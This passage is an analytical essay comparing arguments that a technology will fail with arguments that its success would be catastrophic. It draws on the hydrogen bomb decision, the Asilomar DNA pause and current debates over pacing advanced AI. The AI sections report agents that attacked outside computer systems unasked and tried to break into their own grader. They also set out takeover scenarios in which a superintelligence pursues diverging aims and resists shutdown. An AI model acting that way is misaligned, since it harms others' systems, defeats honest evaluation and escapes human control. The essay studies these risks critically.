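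The catastrophe argument doesn't have this problem to the same degree. At the start, with an even chance of success and a possible loss of $1 billion, a 7% chance of catastrophe was enough to stop the same project. When only $2 million remains to be spent and success is 95% likely, the required chance is only 9%. But rivals also learn from a demonstration that the project is possible. If someone else is then 90% likely to finish it, the required chance rises to 49%.

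People's response to the warning that success would be catastrophic also depends on the project's stage. Early on, the warning concerns a machine that may never exist, so a busy official has little reason to study it. The warning is easier to believe when the machine is nearly ready, but by then its backers have money and careers at stake, and perhaps a rival to fear.

### The hydrogen bomb before 1949

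A hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the "Super", would fuse light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. Its main fuel would be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion larger, with no obvious limit.

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that physicists made the catastrophe argument against this weapon as early as September 1945, when a panel of four advised the government not to develop it. The panel included Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Another member, Arthur Compton, wrote that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the disaster that using the weapon would cause. He suggested that the question might be reopened in ten years.

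Stopping would have been easy then, because nobody knew how to build the bomb and hardly anyone was trying. The physicist Edward Teller, its keenest supporter, later recalled that only three senior physicists had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for about eleven months in total. But nobody turned the panel's advice into a policy or a treaty. Talks on international control of atomic energy failed in late 1946. Within months Fermi was urging work on the Super, and Oppenheimer reluctantly agreed.

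Galison and Bernstein think President Truman probably did not face the question directly until the autumn of 1949. The opponents had four quiet years when the project was easy to stop, but they did not get a decision from Truman, the only person who could have stopped it.

### The 1949 report

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, called for an effort on the Super comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the first American atomic bomb. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee. Oppenheimer chaired the committee's meeting in late October, which eight of its nine members attended.

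The General Advisory Committee (1949) was cautious about whether the hydrogen bomb would work. An atomic bomb would have to ignite the deuterium, almost certainly with the help of tritium, a much scarcer form of hydrogen. Only a full test could show whether a design was sound, which ruled out the compromise of finding out whether the bomb was possible before deciding whether to build it.

The members nevertheless thought that a determined effort had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". Six of them added in an annex that it was "by no means certain that the weapon can be developed at all". Both can be true, since a 60% chance is better than even but far from certain. But neither statement was likely to stop the project, because a government will accept even odds on a weapon it thinks might decide a war.

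The committee also doubted that the Super would be worth its cost. In December, one of the six, the physicist Lee DuBridge, estimated that a bomb with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would destroy only about 100 times the area, and that thirty atomic bombs could probably do the same job against any realistic target. He also estimated that each Super would use material and reactor time that could produce eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he concluded that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper than atomic bombs for the area it destroyed. He meant this as an argument against the weapon, but a general could have taken it as a reason to build one.

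The main objection was moral. The majority, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wrote that using the Super would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians. Because its power had no limit, it "might become a weapon of genocide", and the radioactivity from even a few might have effects around the world. They wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. If the Soviet Union built and used one, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with atomic bombs. Renouncing it might also set an example that put some limit on war.

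Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex in even stronger language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more cautious. They wanted the president to declare the weapon wrong and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. Whether the United States renounced the weapon would depend on the Soviet response. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

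The two groups gave different answers to the objection that someone else would build the bomb. The majority thought a Soviet Super would make little difference, whereas Fermi and Rabi wanted to get the Soviet Union to stop too. Galison and Bernstein criticise both groups. Fermi and Rabi also believed that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, so it is unclear why American restraint had to depend on Soviet restraint. None of the members explained why they had accepted slow work on the Super since 1947 but now opposed it.

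They did understand the importance of timing. The majority thought mankind would be far better off without "a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon" until world opinion changed. Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the Atomic Energy Commission, advised Truman that a decision not to build the weapon would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. His advice is part of the Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949).

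### Truman's decision

Three of the five commissioners, including Smyth, advised Truman not to develop the Super at that time. The other two, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control and to build the weapon if that failed.

The military chiefs said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, asked what moral difference there was between one hydrogen bomb and 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same thousand square miles. According to a colleague, Secretary of State Dean Acheson could not see how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950, a committee of three that included Acheson recommended going ahead, and President Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting.

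The majority's case depended on convincing Truman's advisers that America would be safe even if only the Soviet Union had the Super, and most of them did not believe it. Fermi and Rabi's pledge might have shown whether a race was avoidable, but Truman decided without trying it.

The hydrogen bomb project was entrenched before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. The day after Truman announced the project, he learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. In March he secretly ordered preparations for producing the bomb. In a poll that month, 68% of Americans favoured seeking international control before going ahead.

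### The doubts grow, then collapse

The argument that the project would fail became much stronger during 1950. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the fusion reaction would die out. Estimates of the tritium required kept rising, and in November Dean warned Congress that making a single hydrogen bomb might mean giving up a hundred or more ordinary atomic bombs. A panel under Oppenheimer thought the weapon was unlikely to be ready within five years. The physicist Hans Bethe later wrote that the calculations would have led nearly every scientist to give up.

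Teller did not give up, and the government had already committed itself. Strauss complained that people who had opposed the Super on moral grounds were now seizing on scientific objections. The objections were sound, but many of the people making them had already said they would oppose the bomb even if it worked, so supporters could easily dismiss their technical advice as an excuse.

In March 1951 Teller and Ulam proposed a hydrogen bomb design that would use X-rays from an atomic bomb to compress the fuel, whereas earlier designs had relied on the atomic bomb to heat it. Oppenheimer supported the idea at a meeting in Princeton that June. Bethe, who had hoped that a hydrogen bomb would prove impossible, joined the project. In 1954 Oppenheimer explained that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they do it, and argue about what to do with it only afterwards.

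The new design resolved the main technical doubts. The moral objection still stood, since a working bomb would kill as many civilians as the committee had feared, yet most of the remaining opposition faded too. If Americans could build the bomb, so could the Soviet Union, and Bethe had always said he might work on it in that case. The Korean War had also begun to quieten opponents before the breakthrough. Showing that a technology is feasible, even on paper, can weaken the catastrophe argument as well as the failure argument, because a race that was hypothetical becomes a real prospect.

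In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer proposed postponing the first full test of the hydrogen bomb. The panel reasoned that the bomb could not be developed without testing, and that there might still be time for an agreement with the Soviet Union. The proposal found no support in Washington. Truman tried to delay the test briefly to keep it out of the presidential election, but gave up when advisers said even a short postponement would be too wasteful. The test took place that autumn.

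Fear of the bomb spread much more widely after an American test in March 1954 that was nearly twice as powerful as predicted. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Amid international protests, President Eisenhower seriously considered seeking a halt to tests, but he dropped the idea in June because Strauss and the military chiefs opposed it. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere but kept their bombs.

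### Did the committee object to the weapon or doubt it?

In April 1954, defending himself at a hearing on whether he was a security risk, Oppenheimer said the committee's objection had been that "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made" (Atomic Energy Commission, *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 1954).

The 1949 report mostly supports him, since it says that the bomb would probably work. But it also says that the committee's reasons came "in large part from the technical nature of the super" and the work it would require. About a week before the meeting, Oppenheimer had told Conant he was not sure that "the miserable thing will work". He also conceded at the hearing that nobody could know whether the committee would have taken the same view with the technical knowledge it had later. The members probably objected mainly to the weapon itself, but their doubts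 about whether it would work made it easier to reject. If so, with a better design in 1949, the moral argument might have had fewer supporters.

Herbert York, the Pentagon official who later opposed flying a nuclear-powered aircraft, was the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which Teller had campaigned to create. He reassessed the decision in 1975 in Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, whose summary describes the committee's opposition as "basically correct". The Soviet Union did not test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955, twenty months after the American test that contaminated the fishing boat, so York thought the United States might have missed a chance to prevent the arms race.

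The delay is fairly good evidence that the United States could have waited for a time without much danger, but weaker evidence that the Soviet Union would have waited too. Oppenheimer told the hearing that the United States probably could not have prevented the Soviet programme, though he still believed the world would have been safer if both countries had held back.

### The recombinant DNA pause

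Biologists paused a line of research in 1974, when it was still new. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in mice, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Other researchers feared that the bacteria might escape and give laboratory workers cancer, and Berg put off the final step.

In 1974 a committee of researchers, set up by the National Academy of Sciences and led by Berg, asked scientists around the world to postpone some experiments until an international conference could discuss them. They were mainly experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

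About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. They replaced the pause with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger, on a scale from minimal to high. The precautions included restricted access, protective hoods and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Most work could resume, but a few experiments remained off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

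The biologists asked for much less than the opponents of the hydrogen bomb had. They wanted colleagues to postpone some experiments, not give up a goal, and the conference gave the pause an end date. The pause would also delay their own work. No industry yet depended on the research, and no government thought its survival was at stake. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that research is easier to control than a finished technology, because public agencies pay for much of it and the researchers form a small community that can argue about the details.

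The two cases also differed in the kind of argument made. The biologists mainly warned of a dangerous failure, the escape of an altered organism, and better containment could address that concern. The majority on Oppenheimer's committee objected to a bomb that worked as intended, so no safeguard could have satisfied them. The difference matters because people will more readily accept a pause if they can see what would end it.

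Some scientists came to think that the organisers of the pause had exaggerated the danger, and a 1978 US government report found practically no hazard to the general public. Other critics ask whether anyone knew enough to let the work resume. *Social Control of Technological Risks* raises the possibility that the risk assessment was closer to a ritual, and that humanity took a dangerous step and was lucky. The absence of a disaster can't settle this, because even a step with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster would usually end safely.

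Asilomar can also be criticised because scientists who wanted to do the research wrote most of the rules. Berg and fellow organiser Maxine Singer later said their openness had helped them avoid restrictive laws. Genus and Stirling stress that Collingridge wanted a larger role for people whom experts usually leave out of such decisions. Asilomar did badly by that standard, although having a small, expert group probably made agreement easier.

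### A guide to the stages

The table below is a rough guide drawn from a few cases. Projects do not always go through the stages in order. Truman ordered preparations for production before there was a workable hydrogen bomb, and the nuclear aircraft's engines ran on the ground for years without a flight.

| Stage | What the failure argument needs | What it can achieve | What the catastrophe argument needs | What it can achieve |
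|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | A physical limit, or another strong reason to think the goal is out of reach | Discourages people from starting, until someone finds another route | A known way for the harm to happen, explained to the few people able to do the work | A voluntary pause or renunciation, which may not last unless someone makes it a rule |
| Funding | Evidence that the money would do more good elsewhere | A refusal or a smaller budget | Access to the person who decides, and an answer to "someone else will do it" | Conditions on the money, a funding ban or an offer of a joint pledge |
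| Prototype | Missed targets and slipping forecasts | Cancellation by a funder, or an easier goal | Another use for the team's skills, and a clear point at which to stop | A pause before the decisive test |
| Demonstration | Proof that the test was unrealistic or the result has no practical use | Delay or redesign, and occasionally cancellation | An agreement that rivals can check | Limits on further tests or production |
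| Deployment | A record of poor performance, or a cheaper substitute | Early retirement or replacement | Visible harm, and a way to enforce limits | Restrictions on use, but seldom abandonment |

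## How have the two arguments fared against advanced AI?

Advanced AI is at more than one of these stages, because companies already sell chatbots and coding agents but nobody has built superintelligence, the goal that most alarms critics. The argument that AI will fail has therefore been tested against several years of results. The argument that success would be catastrophic still concerns a machine that does not exist, although its supporters can now cite the behaviour of weaker ones.

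### Predictions that progress would stall

Sceptics have said that AI methods will stop improving, that the products do less than their sellers promise, and that investors will not recover their money. Only the first claim is a prediction that developers will fail technically.

In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the field, argued that neural networks, programs that learn patterns from data, would not reason reliably without help from older, rule-based methods. In 2024 Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, expected only gradual progress. Shapira, who disagrees with Casado, reports in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities* that Casado thought a superhuman machine engineer was impossible because simulating even parts of the universe takes too much computation.

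The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell discussed a more basic limit in CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*. One of them plays rock-paper-scissors with each new chatbot and lets it go first. The human wins every round because the chatbot has already shown its choice, but the chatbot attributes its losses to the human's skill at reading robot minds. The speaker concluded that these systems "can't see outside the box they're in".

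Most of these sceptics did not use their doubts to argue for stopping AI. Marcus's essay recommended a different way of building it. Casado opposed regulation, much as Zhu argued against a moratorium by citing the difficulty of making mirror bacteria. And even if a critic shows that current methods will stall, other methods might still work.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made some of the forecasts himself.

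| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
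| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd forecast faster progress on the two tests than most others did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Developments they expected within six months took between six and eighteen months.

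The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In a large survey at the end of 2024, the typical AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had forecast such progress in July 2025, and Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

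Todd attributes most of his forecasting errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by equal amounts when they were rising by equal proportions. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in some period, the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

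Todd was grading a contest he had competed in, and tests of this type consist of well-defined problems. But the revenue forecasts, which depended on customers' willingness to pay, were also too low.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects advanced AI sooner than he used to. He had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work, and he once gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

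Some of his evidence came from METR, which evaluates AI systems and spent three months inside Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing nearly twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected forecasters' reactions in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his forecast for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027.

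One of Patel's readers, who used AI at work every day, objected that he saw nothing of the sort. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed that current models are not ready to take over all office work. His forecast depends instead on progress in fields such as maths, where a computer can check the answers, and on what that progress implies for AI research.

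Some well-informed people still expect advanced AI to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put it above 50%. Erdil's middle estimate for the automation of all work is 2040. Yet he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam and fold laundry with robot arms at roughly human speed. He also agreed with Kokotajlo that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan, so even the most careful remaining skeptics about speed now accept that the project deserves attention.

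### Oversold products and doubtful profits

The complaint that AI is oversold has held up better. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, and says this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling: "Where is the growth? The job loss?" Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

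Todd agrees that AI has not had large effects on economic growth or employment. But most forecasters, including Todd, expected this, so unlike the stall, it is not a failed prediction. Slow adoption also gives little protection against the danger that critics of superintelligence describe, because a company could automate its own research while most offices still used its chatbot as a search engine.

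Doubts about profit are different again, because a technology can work well and still lose its investors money. Suppose a data centre costs $50 billion and wears out in five years. It has to earn $10 billion a year after running costs to recover that money. If it sells $14 billion of computing a year and costs $3 billion a year to run, it makes a profit of $1 billion a year. If competition then forces prices down by 10%, it earns only $9.6 billion after running costs and makes a loss, even though its computers work as well as before.

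Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the American mortgage crisis of 2008, is sceptical about the trillions of dollars going into AI infrastructure. He debated the subject with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark in *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* (Burry, Clark and colleagues). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors were worried in November 2026 about how companies were financing AI and what the spending would return.

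Only this form of the failure argument could still slow AI substantially, because training large models takes a lot of outside money. Funders can act on it without holding any view about superintelligence. But some investors were still willing to put money into AI, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time that same month. A fall in prices would also leave existing models in place, and a government that wanted AI for its army would not need a commercial return.

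### The case for stopping superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the most uncompromising version of the catastrophe argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start from how developers train modern AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, but nobody writes down what the system should want, and many different inner drives could produce the same good scores.

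They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek sugar because it supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that taste of sugar but supply none. Similarly, they expect a superintelligence to end up with aims that matched its developers' wishes during training but diverge from them once it has new options. It would not need to hate anyone to be dangerous, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off.

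Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that such a system would win, though they do not claim to know how, just as someone can be sure that a chess champion will beat a beginner without knowing the moves in advance. They argue that humanity would not get a second attempt, because developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. They conclude that every country has to stop.

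That last step, the lack of a second attempt, is the hardest to rebut. The step from "training does not guarantee the right aims" to near-certain disaster is much weaker, because a process without guarantees may still usually work. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed, among other things, about how reassuring it is that current AI systems mostly seem pleasant. Yudkowsky and Soares would find this very little reassurance, since a system too weak to take over has little to gain from trying.

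MIRI's communications strategy, published in 2024, follows from this view. MIRI aims to tell policymakers and the public bluntly that AI threatens everyone's life, to get the major powers to shut down the most advanced AI development worldwide. It wants to persuade governments to compel the developers to stop.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, was shorter and less alarming, and it attracted far more support. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. People could sign it even if they thought disaster was unlikely, as long as they believed nobody had yet shown it to be avoidable. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (listed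 in the references of The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*).

People with more moderate estimates also want a pause. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend, recently joined the company's board. Speaking for himself in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control such a system.

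Christiano's case for a pause relies partly on the risk of theft. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and the files that make up a trained model. Otherwise China could steal the system while it was improving rapidly, and an American company that saw its own models going wrong would then find it too risky to slow down. A developer can accept this argument while thinking Yudkowsky and Soares are far too gloomy.

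### A failure of control

Whether all this is an argument about success or about failure depends on what the developers set out to build, as with Baum's machine told to play chess. If they wanted a superhuman system that does what people want, the disaster comes from making the system superhuman but failing to control it.

The philosopher Herman Cappelen and co-authors use the example of a climber to show why progress can make a failure worse. A fall from two metres causes bruises, while a fall from two hundred kills. Equipment that prevents every fall saves the climber, but equipment that prevents only the early slips may lead to the climber's death, because the first real fall then happens from a fatal height. By this reasoning, engineers who remove the small faults from today's AI could give companies the confidence to build systems whose remaining faults are deadly.

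The comparison assumes that a fall is coming. Someone who thinks climbers improve with practice will say that they learn from early slips. AI companies had such a slip in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to break into the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

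Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #188*, OpenAI later withdrew its model GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of failures of this general kind.

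The incident supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since the agents pursued a good grade rather than the task being graded. It also counts a little against their argument, because the fault appeared early, in systems that people could still stop. Developers and critics can therefore draw opposite lessons from it about the next incident.

The wording matters because a proposer can answer a warning about losing control with tests, safeguards and more time, as the biologists did at Asilomar. Most AI developers who take the danger seriously see it as one that such measures can address. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips, regards safety as an engineering problem and expects the laboratories to solve it. According to Mowshowitz, Huang becomes much more cautious when asked to suppose they can't.

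### What believers in the danger have done

Adamala and Glass gave up on making mirror bacteria when they accepted the argument that success would be catastrophic, but many people who accepted the same argument about AI went into the industry. Amodei joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, and by 2016 he was working on its risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He answered it by helping to found Anthropic, on the theory that a careful company could improve the behaviour of the others.

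Others have left their companies. Kokotajlo left OpenAI, and his group now advocates an agreement between the United States and China to pause the most advanced research for a couple of years. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, and the announcement helped bring safety worries to a wider public.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories say there is a real risk that AI will advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

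In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz attributes the number of signatures to this restraint. Signatories did not have to agree that the time for action had come or that AI might kill everyone, and "pacing" was a new word without the associations of "pause" or "shutdown". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The statement is strong evidence that the danger worries many of the people doing the work, but weak evidence that they would accept a halt, because it was carefully worded to avoid that question.

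Amodei went further in September and called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the evaluators.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal, according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman said OpenAI would accept independent evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes him as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks.

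Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. But Trump's government later hosted the technology leaders, who signed a "morally binding" accord that let the companies meet to agree on safety standards. It also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. By then, the strongest calls for restraint were coming from some of the proposers themselves, but the governments that could have bound all of them were not yet convinced.

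Amodei's change of mind is also a case of Collingridge's dilemma. He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because people could have learned little about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 the models were worth studying, but his company had shareholders, rivals and customers to consider.

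### How much time the delays buy

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could work on security and alignment first. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic also delayed the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

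*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what these measures would achieve, with separate figures for an AI that can do all AI research and for one that can do nearly all office work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long the measures would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
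|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | |
| 14-day wait after each new model | AI research: 2 weeks. Office work: 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | AI research: about 2 months. Office work: 3.5 to 5 months (for a wait of 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The six-week delay has so little effect because the research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with their existing models, so the later run starts from better ideas. Lifland thinks the model behind his estimate somewhat understates the delay. The waiting periods would have more effect because they would apply to every new model, but researchers could still use the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

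The two sets of estimates agree partly because Gould and Bostock used a model from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group. Both depend on the group's assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up AI research. The estimates are useful mainly for comparing the measures with each other and with Amodei's aim. He wrote in September that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger, but none of these measures comes close to providing that much time.

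In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h, which he already considered too fast. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the proposed speed to 85 km/h.

Other critics doubt that the delay was much of a sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the training begin. Anthropic had already told investors in October, under the heading of risks, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. Its products still appeared on schedule, which adds to the suspicion that the warning is also advertising. The writer concedes that a false statement to investors would carry legal risk,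 so Anthropic probably did delay something.

The delay had some value. A leading developer postponed a major project because it might be dangerous, though no law required the delay and rivals had not promised to do the same. Lifland values the 14-day rule partly as practice. But if persuasion is measured by how much it slowed the dangerous work, its effect was only days or weeks.

### Reasons for carrying on

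Amodei gives several reasons for not stopping AI development. One is AI's benefits, which matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also thinks that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian states would keep going and build AI first, and he sees no way to enforce a promise from those states to stop.

Lifland accepts that losing to China would be bad but draws a different conclusion. He would have American companies pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the American lead allowed. This situation falls in the middle range of the race models, where each side's best move depends on what it expects of the other. Amodei's argument is strongest if China has already decided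 to race, and trying Lifland's plan is one way to find out whether it has. The attempt would reduce the American lead, and Christiano's point about theft suggests that the lead may be less secure than it looks.

As part of a "race to the top", Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the effect is stronger for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

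Mowshowitz answers in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. If even the best current safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, getting everyone to adopt them does little to make up for getting everyone to hurry. Amodei accepts in a footnote that a company can also set an example from second place. His anecdote about recruits is plausible, but the strategy works only if Anthropic's example has removed more danger than the competition has added, and he doesn't estimate either amount.

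These reasons rest on Amodei's belief that developers can make the risks very small. He rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, arguing that the odds depend on how carefully people build it. Lifland replies that building it carefully would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so making the risks very small would require an international agreement, which Amodei says little about.

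Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The Statement on Superintelligence would bar anyone from building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe to do so. The two rules lead to different decisions across a wide range of uncertainty, which includes Christiano's estimate that no single current method has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. A company following Amodei's rule could keep working despite that estimate, because nobody has shown that control is impossible, but the same estimate would be enough to stop the company under the Statement's rule.
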